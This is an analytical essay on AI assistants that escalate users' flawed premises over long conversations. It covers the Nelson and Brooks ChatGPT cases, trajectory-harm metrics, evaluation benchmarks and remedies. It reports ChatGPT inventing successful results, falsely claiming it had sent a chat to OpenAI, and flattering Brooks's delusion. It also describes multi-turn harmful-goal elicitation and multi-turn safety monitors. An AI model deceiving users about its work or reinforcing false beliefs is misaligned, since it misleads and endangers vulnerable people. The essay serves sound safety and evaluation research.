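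The timing fits the parents' explanation, but Nelson's use of ChatGPT changed along with the model. He went from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 shortly before his death. SFGATE also found that he sometimes said his questions were theoretical or ordered ChatGPT not to dodge them, so some of the escalation came from his insistence. To separate these causes, OpenAI could ask the old model and GPT-4o his April 2024 question, each with and without his later history. If GPT-4o answered even without the history, the new model would be enough to explain the change.

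### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the conversation from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages for a New York Times article, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) adds a day-by-day account. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on Brooks's behalf, reproduces several of ChatGPT's replies with timestamps.

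| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT told him | What he did | Who questioned the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | His remark about mathematics was "incredibly insightful" | Developed a theory and sent screenshots to friends | Brooks asked if he sounded delusional; ChatGPT said no |
| 8 May | The theory was worth patenting and might apply to cryptography | Paid for a subscription and planned a patent application | Nobody, in the published accounts |
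| 13 May | He had already solved real problems with it | Went on to test it on codes | Brooks asked if this was role-play; ChatGPT said no |
| 15 May | He had broken modern encryption and must warn the authorities | Wrote to security agencies and experts | Nobody, in the published accounts |
| 17 May | A security agency was probably watching him | Checked the street before going out | Brooks soon asked a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which encouraged him |
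| 19 May | His brother hadn't seen what he had seen | Played the theory down to his brother | His brother thought he was manic |
| 24 May | The work was sound | Described the claims to Gemini in neutral terms | Gemini said they were almost certainly false |

By the end he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and neglecting his work, food and sleep. He had also called himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn at ChatGPT's suggestion.

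Karin never rechecks her first assumption, but Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. On 13 May it argued that a mere storytelling program could not have produced his results, which included cracked encryption keys. But Hill and Freedman found that ChatGPT had written real programs at first and, when these made little progress, made up successful results, which it then used to defend its earlier claims.

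On 19 May it even listed his requests for peer review and verification among the reasons why he couldn't be deluded.

Whenever Brooks voiced doubt, the sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model would have agreed with him, but ChatGPT kept to the story. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who build on the scene so far. Sycophancy may still have contributed, because someone who asks "do I sound crazy?" usually hopes to hear no.

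Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used OpenAI's own classification tools to measure how much ChatGPT agreed with Brooks. In one conversation of more than 200 messages, Milton reports, the tools marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as agreeing unwaveringly with Brooks and 91% as flattering him for being unique. It isn't clear how ordinary chats would score on the same tools.

### How a second chatbot ended the belief

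Brooks's first attempt to check the theory with Gemini failed. He described the theory in a leading way, and Gemini replied that, if it worked, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history".

By 24 May, he had written to dozens of researchers, and their silence was troubling him. He presented the discovery to Gemini as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT agreed with Gemini.

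Hill and Freedman attribute Gemini's answer to the fact that it received the whole fantastic claim in one message instead of helping to build it. But Gemini hadn't helped build the claim at the first attempt either. The neutral wording probably mattered too, as did the unanswered messages, which had already made Brooks more willing to accept a negative answer.

The two reporters also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 19 messages from the original conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

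This small counterfactual replay suggests that the existing conversation could lead several models, not only GPT-4o, to reply this way. As in *DelusionEval*, though, the new models took over after the problem had begun, so the test doesn't show whether they would have caused it.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it apologised and said it had strengthened a false narrative in a "feedback loop". The apology is poor evidence of what had gone wrong inside the model, since by then agreeing with Brooks meant saying that it had misled him. ChatGPT also kept making things up, telling him that it had sent the conversation to people at OpenAI for review. Adler knew it had no means of doing this, and OpenAI confirmed that it didn't.

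Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had knowingly designed a sycophantic product and cut short its safety testing. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. It had not filed a defence by March 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on handling such cases together, lists his suit. By early February 2026, a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

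### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement gives no figures for how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

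Nelson's conversation of 17 May closely resembles that example, since it began with an urgent warning and deteriorated over ten hours. The statement doesn't as easily explain why ChatGPT refused him in 2023 and advised him in 2025, because those were separate conversations with different models. It also doesn't explain how Brooks's trouble began, because ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after he asked about pi.

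OpenAI has since worked on risks that build up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many unsafe replies remain. The work doesn't yet cover drug advice or delusions, the subjects of these two cases.

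### How the cases fit the four steps

Nelson's case shows gradual escalation without lock-in by a first recommendation. The first step, an early commitment by the assistant, is missing. ChatGPT's first answer was a refusal, which should have protected him if first answers reliably held. The later steps fit better, since he kept returning for advice, ChatGPT built on what he had told it, and the danger grew. But ChatGPT did question the premise, most clearly on 17 May, and then gave advice that ignored its own warning.

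Brooks's case closely fits the first three steps. ChatGPT praised his idea on the first evening, he put time and his reputation into it, and later replies relied on claims ChatGPT had made up earlier. The fourth step fits only partly. The stakes rose, but Brooks kept questioning the premise, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. Unlike Karin, who had paid for everything but the wool, he had little money tied up in the theory, and once he stopped believing in it he had no reason to continue.

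### Why two bad endings can't give a rate or a cause

Brooks's case shows that a user can repeatedly ask the same assistant for a reality check and never get one, but it can't show how often such requests fail. Reporters and lawyers took up these two cases because they ended badly. A user whose chatbot talked them out of a grand theory on the first evening would be unlikely to make the news.

Estimating a rate would also require counting the people who came to no harm. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. But the estimate includes people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT, so it isn't a rate of harm caused by the chatbot. Adler has also cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that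 reflect well on them.

The two cases were chosen for how they ended, which also makes it hard to tell what caused those endings. Like the logs of the 19 people, they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether chatbots agree just as readily with users who stay well.

Both outcomes also have other possible causes. Nelson was anxious and depressed and used drugs heavily, and he might have overdosed even without ChatGPT. His mother accepts that taking the drugs was his choice but believes the chatbot contributed greatly to his death. Brooks's friends encouraged him, and he used more cannabis as the stress grew. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks disagrees because he had smoked it for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

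## Measuring harm over a whole interaction

Nelson's and Brooks's conversations ended badly, but nobody can say how much of the damage came from ChatGPT's advice. To measure that, researchers need to compare where the user ended up with where a different course would have led. *Trajectory-level scoring* judges the whole conversation by this comparison. Most tests of AI assistants record neither outcome and instead use *per-turn scoring*, which judges each reply separately, given the conversation so far.

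### The online shop graded twice

In the shop calculation, Karin had spent 8,000 on the site and the photographs when her chance of earning 60,000 fell to 40%. Advertising would cost another 12,000 and bulk wool 20,000.

A per-turn grader evaluates the assistant's last reply, which recommends buying in bulk. The reply answers Karin's question, and because she has already paid for the advertising, the purchase has an expected gain of 4,000. The grader passes the reply, which is the right judgment for that turn considered alone.

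A trajectory grader looks at the point just after the photographs, when stopping would have cost Karin 8,000 and continuing would have cost an average of 16,000. It counts the difference, an expected loss of 8,000, against the conversation for missing that chance to stop.

A careful per-turn grader could have caught the mistake one turn earlier, when the assistant took on the advertising. It would have had to add the cost of wool, which nobody had mentioned yet, and compare the total with closing the shop, which Karin hadn't asked about. If a grader did this at every turn and recorded the gap between each reply's advice and the best available step as a loss, it would record 8,000 for the advertising and nothing for the wool. This gives the right total, which an average of helpfulness marks would not.

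### A definition of trajectory harm

*Trajectory harm* is the expected loss on the path the user took minus the expected loss on a comparison path:

H = L(path taken) − L(comparison path)

For Karin, this gives 16,000 − 8,000 = 8,000. A negative H means the advice helped. The formula uses expected losses because a lucky order shouldn't make bad advice count as good.

The idea comes from work on causation. On a common account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) puts this account into mathematical form. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, which must be chosen before harm can be calculated and need not be "do nothing".

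Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that such definitions can go in circles. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Something similar can happen if a researcher ranks advisers by how many users would have done better with another one. Suppose three users gain these amounts, in thousands:

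| | Anna | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Adviser B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Adviser C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three users do better with A than with B, two do better with B than with C, and two do better with C than with A. Comparing average losses avoids this circular ranking, and by that measure the three advisers are equally good. But an average can hide harm to individual users. If an adviser reduces one user's loss by 8,000 and increases another's by 8,000, the average H is zero, so a study should also report how many users had a positive H.

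### How the comparison changes the verdict

Karin's trajectory harm ranges from 0 to 16,000, depending on the comparison path. All figures in this table use the 40% chance of success.

| Comparison path | Expected loss on that path | Trajectory harm |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser rechecks the premise after the photographs, and Karin stops | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| A fresh conversation after the photographs leads her to stop | 8,000 | 8,000 |
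| A fresh conversation after the photographs also recommends advertising | 16,000 | 0 |
| A fresh conversation just before the wool purchase recommends buying | 16,000 | 0 |
| Without advice, she would have stayed at the market | 0 | 16,000 |
| Without advice, she would have bought everything anyway | 16,000 | 0 |

Comparing the assistant with an adviser who rechecks the premise shows how far the assistant fell short of good advice, but someone still has to decide how good that adviser should be.

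Giving the same facts to a new copy of the model in a fresh conversation shows whether the earlier conversation caused the harm. If the new copy makes the same mistake, H is zero, even though both copies gave bad advice. Researchers would have to repeat the test because a model's answers vary. If fresh copies told Karin to stop in 60 of 100 attempts and copies with the full history did so in 10 of 100, the history would cost her (0.6 − 0.1) × 8,000 = 4,000 on average, provided that she followed the advice.

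Comparing the assistant's advice with no advice shows whether Karin would have been better off never asking, but it requires a guess about what she would have done alone. Under this comparison, an assistant also does no harm when it lets a user make a mistake she would have made anyway.

A company could pick whichever comparison makes its product look best, so researchers should choose their comparison before they see the results, and preferably report more than one.

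They also have to decide whose knowledge to use. On the first day, Karin put her chance of success at 70%, which made the whole shop worth +2,000. By that figure, the assistant's yes was slightly better than staying at the market (H = −2,000). But an adviser who first found out whether strangers would buy the wool would have given her an average gain of 14,000, so by comparison the yes cost her 12,000. That can't simply be added to the 8,000 for the missed exit, because an early check would have prevented much of the later loss too.

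*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) points out that judgments of harm also depend on how one values the outcomes. Money is a reasonable measure for a shop, but it would miss most of what happened to Brooks, who lost sleep, work and standing with people he knew.

### Simpler measures

Outside an experiment, researchers rarely know a user's chance of success, so they usually can't calculate H. They can still take simpler measures from a record of the conversation and the user's payments. Let *e* be the turn in which evidence against the premise first appears, and *c* the turn in which the assistant reconsiders the premise and changes the plan.

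| Measure | Formula | Karin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Premise revision rate | Conversations with a correction ÷ conversations with evidence that called for one | No correction |
| Turns until correction | c − e | More than 2 |
| Stake added before correction | Sum of payments between e and c | 38,000 |
| Share still recoverable | What the user could get back at c ÷ everything paid so far | 25%, if the wool would resell for 10,000 |
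| Needless reversal rate | Conversations in which the assistant drops a sound premise ÷ all conversations with a sound premise | Does not apply |

The two measures of money are proposals that no known study has used. Counting turns until correction is also a proposal when applied to advice for users, though Duan and colleagues counted the steps agents took to repair their errors.

Existing tests measure rates similar to these two. *DeltaLogic* (2026) gives models a logic puzzle, changes one premise and asks again. Qwen3-4B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where a correct first answer should have changed, and never changed an answer that should have stayed the same. Phi-4-mini kept its answer in only 20% of such cases but made needless changes in 10%. These figures are rough because each model did just 20 puzzles. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also made no needless changes, but only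 because it answered "uncertain" to every revised puzzle. An assistant could likewise avoid needless changes by never committing to an answer, so researchers should count evasive answers separately.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) is a benchmark of conversations about images, each with three turns based on true premises followed by seven based on false ones. It reports the share of replies that correct the false premise at each turn. A running average could hide that a model corrects the user early on but later stops.

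An assistant can respond to a problem without correcting the premise. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents responded to a problem 34 times, but only four of these responses undid part of the damage and none undid all of it. A correction should therefore count only if the next recommendation changes.

Measurements of how quickly an assistant corrects itself also have to include the conversations in which it never does. If an assistant corrects itself after one turn in 10 of 100 conversations and never in the other 90, averaging only the corrected ones gives a misleadingly short correction time of one turn.

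The recoverable share can mislead too. After the photographs, Karin might have got back none of her 8,000. After the wool purchase, she might get back 10,000 of 40,000. The share rises from 0% to 25% while the money she can't recover grows from 8,000 to 30,000.

Needless reversals also cost money. Suppose another user has the same shop and a disappointing month, but her chance of success is still 70%. Telling her to stop after the photographs would cost her 0.7 × 60,000 − 32,000 = 10,000, more than the 8,000 Karin loses by carrying on. If every user with a disappointing month were in one of these two positions, always telling them to stop would do more harm than never telling them to, unless more than about 56% were in Karin's position.

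Agents sometimes abandon good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had correctly set up links to a group of files. Notes left for the agent falsely claimed that it had set up such links incorrectly before. It checked the files, confirmed that its work was right, and then redirected the links to outdated copies anyway. A test that counted only changes of plan would have given the agent credit for this change.

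### What existing evaluations measure

Most evaluations of long conversations assume that the user has harmful aims. One example is HarmAmp, a benchmark from *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026). The researchers gave three models 132 harmful goals, either in one message or over a conversation with a simulated user, and measured how often the models produced harmful content.

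| Model | Goal in one message | Goal spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

A model has more chances to fail in a conversation because it gives more replies, but this doesn't fully explain the higher failure rate. If Llama had failed at its single-message rate in each of four replies, only about a third of conversations would have contained a failure. The rest of the increase may not be due to length, because a single message states the harmful goal more openly. The results show that testing one message at a time can badly underestimate a risk, but not how much worse off an honest user ends up.

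*TRACE* (2026) rates the whole conversation on a scale that starts at "no harm signal" and rises as the user's harmful intent becomes clearer. Karin's conversation would stay at the bottom of this scale because she only wants to sell wool.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to predict failures. After each turn, the system estimates the chance that the first unsafe turn will come one, two or three turns later. It warned of 88.3% of failures, an average of 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%.

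Half of the 10,000 conversations in the dataset were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of the warnings would be false. The false-alarm rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more, which is a problem for monitoring advice that lasts for months.

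The same method could in principle forecast the first payment that is worse than stopping. In Karin's case, that payment is for advertising, and her message about orders from acquaintances came one turn earlier. No known study has tried this.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that comes closer to measuring premise revision. Under the rule, a model judge must treat a reply as harmless if it identifies and corrects dangerous advice from earlier turns. This prevents the judge from marking down a reply just because it follows bad advice. But the rule does not account for delay. An assistant that told Karin to stop after she bought the wool would get the same credit as one that told her before the advertising, although she would have spent 32,000 more by then.

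Li and colleagues make the broadest case for looking beyond single replies. Their term *accumulative AI risk* covers harm that builds up as people use AI repeatedly and each exchange affects the next. They argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for long-term use. The same applies to samples of whole conversations if graders judge only the final answer. The paper reports no measurements of its own.

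Two evaluations partly measure this kind of harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated vulnerable users with conditions such as depression and mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, but they also instructed these simulated users to draw out unsafe replies. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on.

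In that study, the average of the per-turn scores closely matched a separate score for the whole conversation (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). This is good evidence that per-turn scoring may often be enough. But both scores came from models that read the same messages, and neither included anything the user did afterwards.

When researchers do follow what happens to the user's money, good replies and good results can come apart. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ShiJianBench*, ran simulated investors through real price records of about 2,000 Chinese funds from 2021 to 2026. Each investor went through the same market with an adviser and without one, and the researchers averaged the difference:

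Δ = (1/N) × Σ [result with the adviser − result without]

This measure is very close to trajectory harm calculated relative to giving no advice, except that a higher number is better. A model judge also scored the advice for accuracy and personalisation.

| Adviser | Score for advice | Score for investor outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral market information | 15.37 | 60.99 |
| Fixed rules fitted to the investor | 56.28 | 64.85 |
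| GPT-5 | 68.17 | 64.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80.98 | 64.09 |
| Fin-R1, a model trained for finance | 51.04 | 58.66 |

DeepSeek V4 wrote much better advice than the fixed rules did, but the investors it advised did no better. Investors advised by Fin-R1 did worse than those who got only neutral information. A grader who read only the replies would have missed both results.

The method works because a small investor's trades don't move the market, so both runs can use the same prices. But Karin's orders depend on what she does, so no past record shows how many people would have visited her shop if she hadn't advertised.

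### Simulated users who have nothing to lose

The simulated investors at least trade, with imaginary money. Most simulated users just send the next message, so their stakes never rise.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. This made the assistants look more successful than they were with people.

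It is hard to predict how simulated users would distort a test of lock-in. A cooperative simulated Karin might follow bad advice more readily than a real one. She might also report the awkward fact about her buyers more clearly, which would make the premise easier to correct. Simulations can test whether an assistant revises its premise, but measuring how much people invest requires real participants.

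### Judges who know the ending

A judge who knows that the shop failed may think the AI's first yes was more reckless than it was. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. It also cites some evidence that language models' judgments shift in a similar way.

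Small changes in the estimated chance of success have a large effect on H. The cost of Karin's missed exit is 32,000 − 60,000 × p, where p is her chance of success after the photographs. The cost is 8,000 at 40% and disappears at 54%. If hindsight leads a judge to put the chance at 30%, the cost rises to 14,000. One safeguard is to show judges the conversation one turn at a time and have them write down the chance of success before they see what happened next.

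Model judges can also be too lenient. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among their known biases a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning and look only at the final result. Models also rarely find the first mistake in an agent's record. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns a series of decisions about when to intervene, a model judge ranked the option with the worst outcomes highest, probably because it favored fluent, confident replies that recommended too much. Those outcomes came from a reference calculation, so the finding still needs testing on real ones, but a judge with the same bias would probably rate Karin's assistant highly.

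### Blame that user and assistant share

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested how the user's messages and the chatbot's replies each contributed to the worsening conversations. They found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation and rewrote the user's message just before it to be calmer. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In another test, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and continued the conversation. The chatbot's later replies were then 0.41 points less concerning on average, on a ten-point scale, and the effect didn't clearly fade over five turns. Unlike counterfactual replays that keep the user's messages fixed, this test let the simulated user react to the new reply.

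Because changing either side's words helped, dividing the harm into shares is misleading. If Karin buys the advertising only because the assistant recommends it and she is already keen, and both causes are necessary, removing either one saves the full 8,000. The two effects then add up to 16,000, twice the actual harm. A study can avoid this double counting by reporting what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently to the same user, without claiming that the user contributed nothing.

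### Privacy

Someone can see what Karin has at stake only by linking her conversations over months and adding her bank payments. A company that did this for all its users would hold an intimate record of their lives. Li and colleagues warn that concern about long-term harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend obtaining consent, limiting storage and collecting as little data as possible.

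Researchers could recruit volunteers, label the messages in their conversations, and then delete the messages. They would keep only the date and size of each payment, the assistant's recommendation, and whether the assistant revisited the premise. However, volunteers may be unusually careful people, and nobody could later check the labels against the original text.

### A test with known odds

An experiment can avoid many of these problems because the researchers set the odds themselves, but it also needs random assignment. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial of chatbot use in which the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been struggling already.

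The proposed test adds known odds to the earlier idea of giving people money to invest in a small venture. Each participant gets £40, which they can keep or invest through four weekly payments of £2, £6, £12 and £20. A completed venture pays £60 if there is demand. Participants and the assistant can both read on an information sheet that 70% of these ventures have demand.

1. **Randomised first recommendation.** The first reply recommends going ahead, a reliable £3 market test, or neither. The researchers write this reply, and the model writes all the later ones. *NoeVera* (2026) already uses part of this design on AI systems by giving each one the same first recommendation and scoring only what it does when the evidence changes.
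2. **Planted contrary evidence.** After the £6 payment, some participants learn that almost all their buyers are friends. The sheet explains that this happens in 70% of ventures without demand and 20% of those with demand. In 100 ventures, 21 without demand and 14 with demand would get this report, so the chance of success falls to 14/35, or 40%. The other participants hear only about a late delivery. Their chance rises to 56/65, or 86%, and stopping would cost them about £20 in expected gains.
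3. **Rising stakes.** Before each payment, participants ask only about the next purchase, and nobody prompts the assistant to reconsider the venture.
4. **Fresh-conversation control.** For a random half of the participants, a new copy of the model writes each later reply from the sheet, the results, the payments so far and the latest question, without the earlier messages.

The researchers would count each participant's expected loss, whether or not the venture paid out. Someone who stopped right after the report about friends would have lost £8, and someone who completed the venture would be counted as losing £16. The harm from the confident yes is the average loss in that group minus the average in the group that heard "test the market first", including people who never invested. The harm from the conversation history is the average loss with the full history minus the average with fresh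 copies.

The late-delivery group tests whether fresh copies save money after the bad report only because they are quick to tell anyone to stop. If so, they would also talk people out of good ventures, which would raise the needless reversal rate.

Suppose that, among people who got the bad report, the confident yes raised the share who paid for the third stage from 45% to 60%. Detecting this with the usual 80% probability would take about 173 such people in each group. Since 35% of ventures get the bad report, the study would need about 500 people for each first recommendation, and more to find out whether the effect depends on the history.

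Researchers could first run a cheaper trial that uses scripted messages instead of participants. It would measure how often each model revisits the premise and how often it does so needlessly. If models nearly always corrected themselves at the right time, the larger study would be less urgent.

Even the full study would use a £40 gift instead of a person's own savings, and ethical rules would rightly prevent researchers from steering anyone into a loan. To learn how large the losses become in real life, researchers would still have to follow volunteers who are starting their own businesses.

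## Remedies that have been tested

Nobody has run a trial like that, so nobody knows whether any remedy would save users money. But researchers have tested remedies for each step of Karin's story. Some make an assistant wait before it commits, or help it stop relying on an earlier wrong reply. Others flag decisions that would be hard to reverse. A few, most of which predate chatbots, help people abandon a failing project.

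### Waiting before the first answer

Karin's assistant recommended the shop before it knew who had bought her wool. RLAAR, a training method from 2025, discourages such guesses by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for holding back when it lacks information. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes RLAAR's results for a small Qwen model on tasks that arrive in pieces. The model kept 55% of the score it achieved when given the whole task at once, and 76% after RLAAR training.

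Waiting works in these tests because the simulated user always supplies the missing facts eventually. Karin might never mention who her buyers were, so her assistant would have to ask. Chen and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, which trains a model to request the information it needs. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the amount of text by about a tenth but didn't raise scores, which went from 44.3% to 43.3% on maths and from 22.3% to 21.4% on code. Asking questions had little chance to help in this test, though, because the user was going to supply every fact anyway.

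Asking the user questions also delays the answer. The mediator that Liu and colleagues built avoids this delay by restating the user's request before the assistant answers. It follows a short list of rules, which another model writes by comparing failed conversations with complete requests for the same tasks. Under one rule, the mediator treats users as unsatisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it.

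Five examples of each kind of task were enough to produce the rules. Giving the mediator the raw examples instead of the rules worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process.

The benefit varied by task. With DeepSeek V3.2, restating the request raised the success rate from 42.3% to 88.0% on commands to other software, but only from 78.8% to 86.3% on maths. Results also became more consistent. Over five attempts at the same task, the average gap between the best and worst result narrowed by 14 to 17 points, depending on the model.

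But a perfectly clear request, such as "help me get more visitors to my online shop", can still rest on a false premise.

### Finding the misunderstanding afterwards

Waiting doesn't help once the assistant has committed. Deleting all its earlier replies removes useful work along with the mistakes, so *Where Did We Go Wrong?* proposes a more selective method called Loci. When a user rejects a proposal, Loci identifies which of the assistant's earlier interpretations was probably wrong.

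Suppose a user asks for a flight after 6 p.m. and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." It also records, correctly, that she wants a direct flight with a checked bag. She turns down its first suggestion, which leaves four flights:

- Two conflict only with the recorded time.
- One conflicts only with the wish for a direct flight.
- One conflicts with both the recorded time and the bag.

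Loci calculates a weight for each flight by assuming it is the one she wants. If each record has a 90% chance of being right, a flight that requires one record to be wrong gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The flight that requires two wrong records gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. This example simplifies the method slightly by treating all errors alike. The four weights add up to 0.252.

The score of a record is the combined weight of the flights it rules out, divided by that total:

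- Time: (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) ÷ 0.252 = 68%
- Direct flight: 0.081 ÷ 0.252 = 32%
- Bag: 0.009 ÷ 0.252 = 4%

The scores add up to more than 100% because several records can be wrong at once. If the highest score is low, Loci leaves the records unchanged. If it is moderate, Loci prompts the user about the suspect record, and if it is high, Loci deletes the record without prompting the user.

One test used a version of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user. The measure was how many more turns the assistant needed after a first failure, such as a wrong guess.

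| Response to the failure | Average extra turns |
|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 41.8 |
| Check the records, latest first | 20.2 |
| Check the records in Loci's order | 12.0 |
| Delete records in Loci's order without checking | 11.1 |
| Check or delete, depending on the score | 8.1 |

In the game's four categories, the last method needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative that didn't use Loci's scores.

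Starting again took many extra turns because it discarded everything the user had said. If Karin opens a new conversation to escape old advice, she should repeat the facts she has already given. But in a second test with travel and booking requests, starting again took only 3.2 extra turns, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Deleting suspect records without checking them took even fewer, probably because the assistant could easily ask for the details again.

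Llama 3.1 8B was also poor at diagnosing its own conversation. Recovery took much longer when it chose which records to check, and using Loci's order instead cut the number of extra turns by 41%. This result and the success of Scout, the small model trained to find agents' first mistakes, support giving the diagnosis to a separate checker.

In its current form, Loci would not have helped Karin. It needs a complete list of what the user might want, a goal that stays the same, and a user who answers every check correctly. It also needs a visible failure, and Karin never rejected her assistant's advice. The assistant understood that she wanted a shop but misjudged the market. In principle, the same calculation could compare the hypotheses "strangers will pay this price" and "only friends will", but no known study has tried this.

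### Training a model to let go of a bad reply

Chen and colleagues tried to change how a model treats its own earlier replies. They first had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply just before it. The two were about as similar in failed conversations as in successful ones, so models seemed to follow their earlier replies whether those were good or bad. The researchers call this contextual inertia.

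GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. That range covers only tasks that the models usually solved when they had all the facts in one message, so the earlier conversation was already a likely cause.

Their remedy uses the model's own answer to the complete request as a reference. During training, the model writes several final replies to the same conversation, and each reply earns a reward:

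R = correctness + (1/G) × anchor

Correctness is 1 or 0, and G is the number of replies in the group. The anchor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily the original model would have written the same reply if it had received the whole request in one message. In the snowball problem, a model given all the facts at once would probably reach five hours. A reply that follows this reasoning gets a high anchor, while one that stays at three hours gets a low one.

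Researchers trained four small open models on maths problems, using only conversations in which the model did worse than when it was given the whole problem at once. They then tested the models on maths and coding problems given in pieces, and on maths problems in which the user first gave wrong numbers and later corrected them. The average score rose from about 51% to 63%.

Ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers reached about 60% on the same tests, so the anchor accounts for less than a third of the gain. But the anchor may matter more for advice, because it also worked without an answer key. In one comparison, training with the anchor alone did about as well as training that also rewarded correct answers.

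The trained models still used their earlier replies. Their final answers stayed close to good replies and moved away from bad ones, which an assistant needs to do to revise its premises. This method can also be combined with waiting for more information. The Qwen model that kept 76% of its score with RLAAR kept 74% with this method alone, and 77% when the researchers also told it to hold back if it lacked information.

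The remedy needed little extra computation at run time. In a separate test, a trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 17% more text on maths problems given in parts and 6% less on code. Its accuracy on maths problems given whole fell from 78.2% to 75.4%.

The method can't train a model to give better advice than its own reference answer. If the assistant would recommend advertising even after reading all of Karin's sales reports in one message, this training would teach it to recommend advertising in a long conversation too.

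### Checking how hard a step is to reverse

Early commitments are less dangerous when they can be undone. Karin could have cancelled a shop site after a month's trial, but she can't return the photographer's work. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to research agents, which search the web and write reports. There, a commitment is a claim that the agent accepts and then builds on.

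DeepRewind keeps a map of the agent's sources, assumptions and conclusions, and how they depend on one another. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how accepting it would change the map. The system then estimates three things on a scale from 0 to 1: how far the claim would narrow the alternatives (N), how much contrary evidence it would push aside (L), and how much later work the agent would have to redo if the claim proved false (C). It also estimates the chance that later research would expose a mistake (T).

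risk = (N + L + C)/3 × (1 − T)

In one version, the system blocks a claim if the risk reaches a threshold, and the agent can then look for more evidence. If strong evidence later contradicts a claim the agent has already accepted, DeepRewind withdraws that claim and everything that depended only on it, but keeps findings that have other support.

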